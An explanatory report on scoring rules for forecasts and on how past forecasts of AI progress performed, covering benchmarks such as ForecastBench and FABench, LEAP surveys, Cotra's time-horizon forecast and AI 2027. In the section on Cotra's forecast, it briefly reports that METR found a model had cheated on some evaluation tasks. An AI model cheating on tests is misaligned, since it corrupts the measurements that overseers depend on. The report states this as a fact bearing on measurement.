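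The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids choosing a threshold by adding up the Brier scores at all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be z or less, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y was z or less and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is in the same units as the quantity, and for this forecast it is $9.1 billion.

The CRPS also equals the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two such draws. Here that is $14.1 billion minus $5.0 billion. A point forecast has no spread, so the second term is zero and the CRPS is the absolute error. The CRPS therefore scores point forecasts and full distributions on the same scale.

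The table below shows how the CRPS depends on the spread. All four forecasts have a median of $16 billion.

| Log spread | Chance of more than $4.7 billion | Chance of more than $30 billion | CRPS if revenue is $30.4 billion | CRPS if revenue is $16 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (point forecast) | 100% | 0% | $14.4 billion | $0 |
| 0.25 | Almost 100% | 0.6% | $11.6 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 0.5 | 99% | 10% | $9.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
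| 1.0 | 89% | 26% | $8.2 billion | $4.3 billion |

All four forecasts correctly predicted that revenue would rise, and their medians have the same absolute error. The widest forecast has the best CRPS, but the point forecast would have had the best if revenue had been $16 billion. Forecasters can't know the outcome beforehand, so they do best on average by reporting the spread they believe.

### Four scores from one decision

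The directional miss, the absolute error, the Brier score and the CRPS can all be built from the cost of one kind of mistake. Suppose a laboratory can reserve extra computing capacity, which it will need only if revenue exceeds a threshold t. Reserving the capacity costs c, and needing it but not having it costs 1 unit of money, so the cost ratio is c. A laboratory that trusts the forecast will reserve capacity whenever the forecast puts the chance of exceeding t above c, because this saves money on average.

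With hindsight, the laboratory can make two mistakes. If it reserves capacity it doesn't need, it wastes c. If it fails to reserve capacity it needs, it loses 1 but saves c, so the mistake costs 1 − c. Doubling these costs gives exactly the four scores.

With one threshold and an even cost ratio (c = ½), the laboratory acts when the probability is above 50%. Either mistake costs ½, which doubles to 1, so a directional miss scores 1 and a hit scores 0.

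For a single threshold, the Brier score equals twice the cost of mistakes, added up over all cost ratios c. Suppose the forecast probability is p. If revenue exceeds the threshold, laboratories with cost ratios above p make a mistake by not acting, and the total is 2∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)². If revenue does not exceed the threshold, laboratories with cost ratios below p make a mistake by acting, and the total is 2∫₀ᵖ c dc = p².

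When every threshold is counted and the two kinds of error are weighted equally, a chance above 50% is treated as a prediction that the outcome will exceed the threshold. The chance is above 50% only for thresholds below the forecast's median, so the errors are the same as those made by using the median as a point forecast. As before, they add up to the median's absolute error.

At each threshold, a forecast's total loss over all cost ratios is its Brier score. Adding up the Brier scores over all thresholds gives the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

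| | Even cost ratio (½) | All cost ratios |
|---|---|---|
| **One threshold** | Directional hit or miss | Brier score |
| **All thresholds** | Absolute error of the median | CRPS |

For the invented revenue forecast, the scores in the top row are 0 and 0.00005 at a threshold of $4.7 billion, and 1 and 0.80 at $30 billion. The scores in the bottom row are $14.4 billion and $9.1 billion. A directional score uses the least information of the four, because it covers only one threshold and only people for whom the two mistakes are equally bad.

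The table can also use other cost ratios. A ratio of 0.2 at every threshold gives the lopsided penalty that makes the 80th percentile the best number to report. Arnold and colleagues note that adding up such scores over every percentile gives the CRPS again.

Ehm and colleagues explain that other proper scores for yes-or-no events come from giving the cost ratios different weights. The Brier score weights them all equally. The log score weights each cost (before doubling) by 1/(c(1 − c)), so ratios near 0 and 1 count most. A cheap precaution against a disaster has a cost ratio near 0, and people might take it if the forecast is 1% but not if it is 0.1%. The log score therefore suits forecasts of rare disasters better than the Brier score, which hardly distinguishes between those two forecasts.

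Scores based on decisions are always proper. If people take whatever action is best according to the forecast, forecasters who want them to do well should report what they believe. Shahroudi and colleagues use this fact to design scores for particular tasks, such as deciding how much stock to order.

### Giving some thresholds more weight

The ordinary CRPS counts every threshold equally, but some may matter more than others. The threshold-weighted CRPS multiplies the Brier score at each threshold z by a weight w(z) before adding them up:

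twCRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² w(z) dz

Suppose a laboratory already has enough computing capacity for $20 billion of revenue and cares only about revenue above that. It could give thresholds above $20 billion a weight of 1 and those below a weight of 0. The invented forecast would then score $6.9 billion, so about three-quarters of its original CRPS came from the thresholds above $20 billion.

This weighted score is proper but not strictly proper, because what forecasters report about zero-weight thresholds doesn't affect their scores. According to Shahroudi and colleagues, the score is strictly proper if every weight is above zero. Giving thresholds below $20 billion a small weight would therefore give forecasters an incentive to report their true beliefs over the whole range.

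A weight of 1/z gives the CRPS of the logarithm of revenue. This score suits quantities that grow exponentially, for the same reasons that log error does. On this scale the invented forecast scores 0.41, while its median alone has a log error of 0.64.

Organisers must choose the weights before they know the outcome. With hindsight, someone could make the same revenue forecast look nearly perfect by choosing a threshold of $4.7 billion, or poor by choosing $30 billion. Even a rule announced in advance can cause trouble if it weights some outcomes more heavily than others.

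Suppose a forecaster believes a dramatic jump in AI capabilities has a 10% chance of happening. If the organisers score the forecast only if the jump happens, the forecaster does best by reporting 100%, because the forecast isn't scored if the jump doesn't happen. If they score every forecast but multiply the Brier score by nine when the jump happens, the forecaster does best by reporting 50%. Allen and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

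The threshold-weighted CRPS avoids the forecaster's dilemma because its weights depend on the threshold, not on the outcome. A forecaster who exaggerates the chance of revenue above $30 billion will get a worse score in every year when revenue is below that level.

Allen and colleagues also describe an outcome-weighted CRPS, which scores only the cases in which the outcome passes the threshold. It stays proper by cutting off the part of the forecast below the threshold and rescaling the rest. It measures how well the forecaster predicted the size of an extreme event, but not the probability the forecaster gave to that event. The usual remedy is to add a Brier score for whether the event would happen.

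### How tests of AI forecasters score direction

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the Brier score to test AI systems as forecasters, including on directional questions. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and the rest from regularly updated data. The data questions are mostly about changes, such as whether a chess player's rating will increase by a given date. Another is whether the number of protests in Niger will "increase by at least 10% over this month's value".

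The 10% margin makes the protest question harder than predicting any rise, since a small rise counts as a "no". Forecasters answer each data question for eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead. These forecasts are not independent, because a single lasting jump in a series can settle several of them at once.

Before a market question's outcome is known, ForecastBench scores a forecast by its squared difference from the latest market or crowd probability. This encourages forecasters to report their honest probabilities if the crowd's later probability is correct on average, but a forecaster who knows better than the crowd may not get credit until the outcome is known.

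In ForecastBench's first results, the median forecast of superforecasters (people with outstanding records) had a Brier score of 0.096. The best AI model scored 0.122, almost the same as the general public's median of 0.121. By July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. AI caught up first on the data questions, which the institute attributes partly to AI's strength at looking up figures and working out how often events happen. The comparison relies on forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024, so it requires statistical adjustments for the change in questions.

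A market price is a harder baseline. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench scored worse than they would have by copying the market price they were given, and that none clearly beat that price.

Wang and colleagues' test, FABench, consists of questions about events that happened after the AI models' training data ends, and it restricts the models to information published before the forecast date. A fixed rule sets the thresholds for questions about regular data releases. For official statistics, the threshold is usually the last published value. For share prices and other market data, it is the closing price on 30 June 2026, the day before the forecast date. Because the rule uses only earlier figures, nobody can adjust the threshold to suit the outcome.

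One FABench question asks whether British economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first reported for the previous quarter. The answer could be "no" even if the economy grows, because the question is whether growth will speed up. For company earnings, the threshold is the midpoint of the company's own guidance, if it gave any, so those questions are about whether the company will beat expectations.

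Wang and colleagues convert the average Brier score to a Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √(average Brier score)). A forecaster who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect forecaster gets 100. Taking the square root of the average doesn't change how forecasters rank, but taking it for each question before averaging would turn the Brier score into absolute error, which is not a proper scoring rule.

The best AI system had a Brier Index of 58.4 (a Brier score of 0.173) on the main set of 287 questions. The index depends heavily on the questions. On the main set, where 62% of the answers were "yes", forecasting 62% for every question would have scored only 51.5. On another FABench set, where only 22% of the answers were "yes", forecasting 22% for every question would have scored 58.4, the same as the best system's score on the main set.

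FABench also reports calibration separately. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were almost equally accurate overall, with Brier Indexes of 57.5 and 58.4, but the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies was 11 percentage points for Claude and 6 for GPT-6. A person comparing a probability with a cost ratio would therefore have reason to prefer GPT-6's forecasts.

Metaculus uses a log score in FutureEval, its series of tournaments for AI forecasters. In spring 2026, 56% of the questions were yes-or-no, 31% were numeric and the rest were multiple choice. Many were about events, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March, and had no earlier value to measure a change from. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions resolved to "no", so a forecaster who gave every one a 33% chance of "yes" would have had a Brier score of 0.22 without knowing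 anything about the individual questions.

Metaculus compares a team of AI systems with a team of professional forecasters by dividing the AI team's probability for the actual outcome by the professionals' and multiplying the natural logarithm of the result by 100. If the AI team gives an event 60% and the professionals give it 50%, the AI team gains 18 points if it happens and loses 22 if it doesn't. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points over 99 questions. On a yes-or-no question, that margin is equivalent to giving the right answer 50.6% instead of 50%, and it was well within the range of chance.

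Log scores can be exploited on numeric questions because they depend on how much probability a forecaster puts close to the outcome. Some people running AI systems did this on questions about counts, such as Airbus aircraft deliveries, by putting all the probability on narrow spikes at whole numbers. This raised their scores without any better knowledge of the count. Metaculus now converts such questions so that each whole number is a separate answer. The spikes would hardly have improved the forecasters' CRPS, because they barely change the probability of exceeding each threshold.

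In FABench, Wang and colleagues asked AI models for both a probability and a median on 167 questions with numeric outcomes, but scored only the probabilities. Measuring the absolute errors of the medians would have shown whether the systems that best predicted a rise also best predicted its size.

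## How past AI forecasts did on direction, level and probability

Few AI forecasts have both a clearly worded question and a known outcome. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The existing records come in different forms, and few can be scored on all three of direction, level and probability.

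### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people, including superforecasters and experts in particular fields, to forecast threats to humanity such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The institute rewarded accuracy and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had outcomes, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

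The table gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to four AI outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
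| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Direction is hardly worth scoring here, as with the AI Digest survey's benchmarks. On level, both groups underestimated progress. Every probability in the table is below 50%, so each group's median must have been too low on the three benchmarks and too late on the Olympiad.

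The probabilities are presumably the chances the groups gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, so the outcome set the threshold. Comparing them with a 50% forecast on an ordinary yes-or-no question would be unfair, because a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities of this kind are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and average 50% over many questions.

If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would give them an average probability of 9.7% or less about one time in 1,000, and 24.6% or less about 4% of the time. But they aren't independent, because a better language model raises all three benchmark scores and also helps with the Olympiad. If the four always moved together, the chances would be about 10% and 25%. The superforecasters' record is therefore fairly good evidence that they expected too little of AI, while the experts' record could more easily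 be bad luck. The resolved questions also covered other signs of AI progress, so the institute may have chosen these four because they were surprising.

On climate technology, forecasters overestimated progress instead. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts predicted more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

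Across all resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

### How "no change" and the trend performed

The institute also compared the participants' forecasts with two mechanical baselines, "no change" and "the current trend continues". Individual forecasters didn't beat either baseline. Taking the median of their forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat "no change", but it didn't beat "the current trend continues".

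The institute says this happened because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. A quantity that grows by 2% a year is only about 6% higher after three years, so a forecast of "no change" is closer than a forecast of a 20% rise.

Rare events favour "no change" for a different reason. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere gives the example of a pandemic with a 2% chance of starting each year. In each year without one, a forecaster who correctly says 2% gets a Brier score of 0.0004, while one who says 0% gets a perfect score of zero. The chance of three such years in a row is 94%, so over a period as short as the tournament's, the forecaster who says 0% will usually score better despite making the worse forecast.

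The 2% forecaster usually takes the lead once a pandemic starts, with a Brier score of 0.96 for that year against the 0% forecaster's 1. The lead is tiny, whereas the log score would give the 0% forecaster an infinite penalty.

Adding more questions about rare events helps less than one might expect. If ten independent risks each have a 2% chance of happening per year, there is a 55% chance that none happens in three years. A good record of forecasting "no change" on such questions is therefore poor evidence that the risks are small.

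On the four AI outcomes, a forecast of "no change" must have done badly, because AI improved faster than both groups' median forecasts. The overall comparison combines these outcomes with slow-moving ones from other fields, so it can't show which baseline is best for AI. It also can't show whose views on long-term risk to trust, because the institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of existential risk.

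### LEAP's forecasts for 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked participants to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The starting value was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

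On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's forecast for December and close to the other two forecasts.

The forecasts were low even compared with past trends. If the horizon had kept doubling every 196 days from the survey's opening date, as in METR's long-run trend, it would have reached 3.7 hours by the end of December. At the 131-day doubling time since 2023, it would have reached 5.8 hours. These doubling times are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends at 80%.

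Even so, the medians may look accurate at the end of the year because METR has published so few newer figures. When Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* checked METR's data file on 6 October, Mythos Preview's 3.1 hours was still the longest 80% horizon, and newer leading models had no 80% figure. The estimate for Mythos Preview was very uncertain, with a range of 1.6 to 6.7 hours.

In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the longest 50% horizon of public models at 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In Metavert's table, 50% horizons are between about 4 and 10 times as long as 80% horizons. Dividing 27 hours by these ratios gives an 80% horizon of 2.6 to 6.3 hours, and using Mythos Preview's ratio of 5.6 gives 4.8 hours. The LEAP medians were therefore probably too low, though this estimate is rough because the ratios come from the older tasks.

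The choice of method also matters at this scale. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts at METR's tasks would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%. If the same correction applied to the 80% horizon, Mythos Preview's would be 4.0 to 4.6 hours, already above every group's median.

An earlier LEAP forecast was further off. In the survey of November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level forecast for the end of 2030, soon after the survey closed.

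The experts' error looks smaller when the percentages are converted into numbers of problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two problems, or about three too few. The forecast was certainly too low, but 15 problems are too few to measure reliably by how much.

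### A forecast that looked wrong and then looked right

Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows why judging a forecast early can be a mistake. On 14 January, when the longest 50% time horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra predicted it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra went higher because progress might have sped up, according to Planned Obsolescence.

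METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. In March, Cotra therefore raised the forecast for December to over 100 hours, if anyone could measure a horizon that long. Treated as a lognormal distribution, the January forecast implied only about a 1% chance of a horizon over 100 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, which is within the range Cotra forecast in January and 3 hours above the median. The January forecast therefore does well on direction, level and probability, while Cotra's March guess is too high by a factor of almost 4. Both assessments are provisional, because December isn't over and the November tasks are not the ones Cotra had in mind.

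The verdict also depends on how METR scores runs in which a model cheats. According to Metavert, METR found in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The first figure is below Cotra's original range and the other two are above it. METR didn't consider any of the three reliable.

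### How LEAP and other forecasters revised

LEAP also asked in both summer 2025 and spring 2026 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040 on the writer Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Credit cards are at level 7 on this scale, electricity at level 8 and the rise of humans at level 10.

| Group | Average forecast, 2025 | Average forecast, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
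| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters changed their forecasts most, which closed about half of the gap between them and the experts. This fits the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters had underestimated AI more than the experts had. But participants disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Only 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one.

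Forecasts of when AI will match humans have also moved. Sarma and colleagues compare two large surveys of AI researchers, held about a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, and the one for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, to 2116.

Sarma and colleagues consider the direction of this shift robust because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. They are much less confident in the dates. The two questions describe similar abilities, but their answers are 69 years apart, and rewording a question can shift its answer by 10 to 15 years.

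Agreement on the direction of revisions is weaker evidence than it may seem, because people who answer surveys, trade on prediction markets and build models all follow the same AI news and could all be overreacting to it. Only outcomes can show whether the revised dates are better than the old ones.

### Grading AI 2027 by its pace

AI 2027 was a scenario, so it gave a single path for each quantity and no probabilities. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it by how fast the world was moving along each path. A pace of 0.5 means the world moved half as fast as the scenario.

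If a quantity changes steadily, its pace is the actual change divided by the predicted change:

pace = (y − r)/(f − r)

Here y is the outcome, f the forecast and r the starting value. A positive pace means the direction was right, and a pace below 1 means the scenario predicted too much change. The forecast is closer to the outcome than "no change" when the pace is above 0.5. At the overall pace of about 0.65, the scenario's error was 35% of the predicted change, compared with 65% for a forecast of "no change".

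The scenario did much worse than this on SWE-bench Verified, the test of real software problems. It predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, so progress was about 0.2 times the predicted pace. The scenario got the direction right but missed the level by 10.5 points, while a forecast of "no change" would have missed by 2.5.

The scenario slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, predicting $18 billion for 2025 when it reached about $20 billion. But it overestimated the company's valuation, which reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

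The overall grade depends on how the graders combine the predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo get 58% to 66% when they first average within categories such as revenue and computing power. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, which was mostly on pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo thought this gave computing power too much weight.

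The grade for the forecast of METR's 80% time horizon depends on which version of the forecast is used. Actual progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central version of the forecasters' model predicted, but 0.66 times as fast as predicted by their published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the public forecast, while 1.04 is more useful for judging the model.

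### AI 2027 in 2026

Some of the scenario's figures for 2026 can already be checked, though the year isn't over. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue. Anthropic's revenue was about $81 billion by the end of October, so the scenario's figure was too low by a factor of about 1.5.

The forecast was far too high on time horizons, at least by published measurements. A central path in the group's model had an 80% horizon of about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026, while the longest Metavert found was 3.1 hours. METR's tasks couldn't have measured a horizon of 120 hours, but an 80% horizon that long is very unlikely given the 27-hour figure for the 50% horizon.

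Naam makes a similar comparison using the length of real tasks that AI completes inside companies. At an 80% success rate, the scenario's horizon was 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. Part of this gap comes from the difference between tests and real work rather than from forecasting error.

The scenario went from too fast to too slow on its most important effect, how much AI speeds up AI research. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded this effect as behind the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's study of Anthropic to estimate that it was five months ahead. Anyone who had slowed this part of the scenario to correct the earlier error would have made it less accurate.

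### Older records

The funder Open Philanthropy commissioned the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament in 2019. Of its 111 questions, 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the combined forecast on each question as it stood when the question closed.

Across all 69 questions, Prieto found no bias towards fast or slow progress, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The forecasts were too low on benchmarks but too high on computing power and the number of research papers. They were also slightly too high on economic measures, though this could be chance.

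To measure accuracy, Prieto used a version of the log score in which higher is better and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the question's range scores zero. About 70% of the forecasts scored above zero. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions about quantities on the site. So the forecasters knew something about AI, but either these questions were harder than usual or forecasters put less effort into them. Longer-range forecasts did no worse than shorter-range ones.

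When forecasts were too high, they were often far too high. The outcome fell below the 10th percentile of the forecast distribution more often than between the 10th percentile and the median. An average or a hit rate wouldn't show this, but the size of the error would matter to a company that had bought equipment based on the forecast.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a smaller contest in 2021. The forecasters expected the best score on the MATH benchmark to be about 13% by mid-2022, and it was about 50%. But they were too optimistic about a test of whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures. These older records show that forecasters have underestimated benchmark progress before, but the records cover systems far weaker than today's.

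### Do the errors have a stable sign?

The table puts the records side by side, with the 2025 AI Digest survey for comparison. Outcomes for 2026 are the latest available.

| Record | Direction from the last value | Sign of the error | Size of the error | Error of "no change" | Probability given to the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, four AI outcomes | Almost certain to be up | Too low on all four | Not published | Not published | 9.7% (superforecasters), 24.6% (experts) |
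| AI Digest survey, seven quantities | 7 of 7 right | Five too low, two too high | From almost nothing to a factor of 3.2 | Larger on six of seven | Medians only |
| AI 2027, SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | Right | Too high | 10.5 points | 2.5 points | None given |
| LEAP, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Right | Too low | At least 19 points | At least 26 points | Median only |
| LEAP experts, 80% time horizon, 2026 | Right | Slightly too high so far | 0.3 hours | 1.6 hours | Median only |
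| Cotra, 50% time horizon, 2026 | Right | Slightly too low so far | 3 hours | 22 hours | Outcome inside the 60% range |
| 2019 Metaculus tournament | Not scored | Low on benchmarks, high on computing power and papers | Not published | Not published | Better than chance on about 70% of questions |

Forecasters have usually underestimated benchmark scores. The main exception is SWE-bench Verified, where both the 2025 survey and AI 2027 were too high. These two misses amount to one surprise, because they concern the same benchmark in the same year. The best score was already above 70% at the start, so it had less room to rise than scores on most of the other tests.

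Prieto suggests that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined benchmarks while its effects on the world lag behind. The survey's forecast of public concern fits this pattern, since respondents expected concern to rise much more than it did. Revenue doesn't fit, because it is surely an effect on the world and has exceeded the survey's forecast for 2025 and both of AI 2027's. Prieto also doubts that some of the tournament's other measures had much to do with AI. One of them measured the power of supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

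Raising all the benchmark forecasts by the same amount would hardly have improved them in 2025. On the four survey benchmarks scored in percentages, the average error on the logit scale was 0.54. Raising every forecast by the average amount by which the group had been too low would have reduced the error only to 0.53, even though this correction was calculated from the outcomes. It would have improved the forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld but worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath.

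The sign of past errors is therefore a reason to give more weight to high outcomes on new benchmarks, for example by widening the upper half of a forecast range, but it isn't stable enough to justify adding a fixed amount to every forecast.

### Right on direction, wrong on level?

Every median in the table with a known starting value got the direction right, which supports the first half of the common claim that AI forecasters get the direction right and the level wrong. However, always predicting "up" would have done as well on direction.

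The second part is too harsh if "wrong" means useless. The survey's medians were more accurate than a forecast of no change on six of seven quantities, and so far Cotra's forecast and both of LEAP's have been too. The exceptions are the survey's forecast of public concern and AI 2027's forecast for SWE-bench Verified. In both cases the forecasters predicted a large change and the quantity hardly moved.

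The yes-or-no predictions in the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, support the saying better. Each edition contains about ten predictions for the next 12 months, and the following edition grades them. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 23 were misses and 13 were "partials", which were right on direction but failed a specific condition. The latest set, which covered late 2025 and most of 2026, had two hits, five partials and three misses.

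The report's hit rate across all 69 predictions is 67% if those that partly came true count as correct on direction, and 48% if they count as failures. Someone who had predicted that each of the 69 would not fully come true would have been right 52% of the time, slightly more often than the report's 48%.

That comparison is a little unfair because the report deliberately covers unlikely events. A 48% hit rate would be excellent if the events had a 20% chance of happening and poor if they had an 80% chance, but the report gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell which is closer to the truth.

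The report attributes its misses to "timing, more than direction". In 2023, for example, it predicted that a group would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. It graded this a miss in 2024, though spending later passed that threshold. Almost any prediction of growth comes true eventually, so being right without a deadline is little evidence of skill. Even by the report's own standard, a prediction that comes true too late should count as a miss.

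The trend is a harder baseline to beat than "no change", and there is little evidence that forecasters can beat it. The 2022 tournament's median forecasts didn't. Cotra's January forecast has so far, because Cotra expected the time horizon to grow faster than its long-run trend and it has. LEAP's experts implicitly predicted slower growth than any of METR's trends, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means a doubling time of about 216 days. If METR publishes an 80% horizon above 3.7 hours before the year ends, the experts will have been right that the horizon would grow but wrong that its growth would slow down.

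## Which kind of accuracy AI governance and laboratory decisions need

LEAP's experts forecast that AI's time horizon would grow in 2026, but that its growth would slow. They may turn out to be right about the growth but wrong about the slowdown. An official deciding whether to keep watching AI progress could ignore that error, but a laboratory using the forecast to decide when to order harder tests might order them months too late.

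### When a probability justifies acting

In *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, Granger and Pesaran argue for a closer link between evaluating forecasts and making decisions. They illustrate this link with a problem with two states and two actions. In its simplest form, a harmful event either happens or doesn't, and someone must decide beforehand whether to take a precaution.

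| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

A precaution costs C, and the event it guards against causes a loss of L to anyone who hasn't taken it. If the event has probability p, doing nothing costs pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when p is greater than C/L, the cost ratio. *GenCast* (2023) applies this rule to weather forecasts and traces it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

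If a precaution prevents only part of the loss, the cost ratio is the precaution's cost divided by the part it prevents. For example, a $1 million precaution that prevents 60% of a $10 million loss has a cost ratio of 1/6, or about 17%.

People who accept the same forecast can rightly act differently. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist who give different weights to security risks and the benefits of innovation. If a forecast gives a 20% chance of serious harm, someone whose threshold for acting is 10% should act, and someone whose threshold is 40% shouldn't.

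A directional forecast doesn't give the probability that this rule requires. Forecaster A was right on 28 of 40 questions about whether progress would be faster or slower than its trend. Progress was faster in 22 cases, and A missed five of them. A predicted "faster" 24 times in all. Suppose a laboratory loses 1 unit whenever progress is faster and the laboratory hasn't prepared. The table shows its total cost over the 40 cases.

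| Cost ratio | Prepare when A predicts "faster" | Always prepare | Never prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.4 | 4 | 22 |
| 50% | 17 | 20 | 22 |
| 90% | 26.6 | 36 | 22 |

A's predictions help a laboratory only if its cost ratio is between 31% and 71%. Progress was faster in 31% of the cases where A predicted "slower" and in 71% of the cases where A predicted "faster". Whatever A predicts, a laboratory should always prepare if its ratio is below 31% and never prepare if it is above 71%.

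*GenCast* also uses relative economic value, which is 0 for a forecast that saves no more money than knowing how often the event happens, and 1 for a perfect forecast. *Seamless prediction of high-impact weather events* (2023) notes that a forecast's value peaks for users whose cost ratio equals the event's frequency. For A, that ratio is 55%, and the value there is 0.38, the same as A's Kuipers score. The Kuipers score therefore measures how useful a set of directional calls is to the users it suits best, and other users get less value from it.

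### Four kinds of decision

Decisions about AI differ in what would change the best action, and so in which score suits them.

| Kind of decision | What changes the best action | Example | Suitable score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | The side of the plan's assumption on which the outcome falls | Bringing a safety review forward or putting it back | Hit rate and Kuipers score, relative to the plan's assumption |
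| Threshold | The chance of crossing a fixed value | Preparing for a law that applies above a certain revenue | Brier score at that value |
| Scale | The amount needed | Ordering computing capacity | Absolute error, a lopsided penalty or the CRPS |
| Tail | A small chance of a very large loss | Keeping an emergency plan ready | Log score, or a CRPS weighted towards extreme values |

Some decisions don't depend on a forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend that investment in innovation continue whatever people believe about AI timelines, and that workforce policy respond to effects already visible in the labour market.

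### Bringing a plan forward or putting it back

Suppose a laboratory reviews its safety plan every quarter and can move the next deadline by one month in either direction. It only needs to know whether progress will be faster or slower than the plan assumes. If the plan assumes that time horizons double every 7 months, a forecast that they will grow is useless, because the plan already includes that growth. The forecast should instead use the 7-month doubling time as its reference value.

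A hit rate is a fair score here as long as wrongly moving the deadline earlier does about as much harm as wrongly moving it later. If being late is much worse than being early, the laboratory should bring the deadline forward even when faster progress is unlikely, so it again needs to know the probability of faster progress.

Many decisions that look like this also depend on how long something takes. When Anthropic explained changes to its safety goals, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, "when powerful AI may be developed", but it still planned to complete the first phase of that work. If such a network took three years to build, shortening the forecast for powerful AI from 24 months to 18 would not change whether the network could be ready in time, but lengthening it to 48 would.

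### Thresholds in law and in company policies

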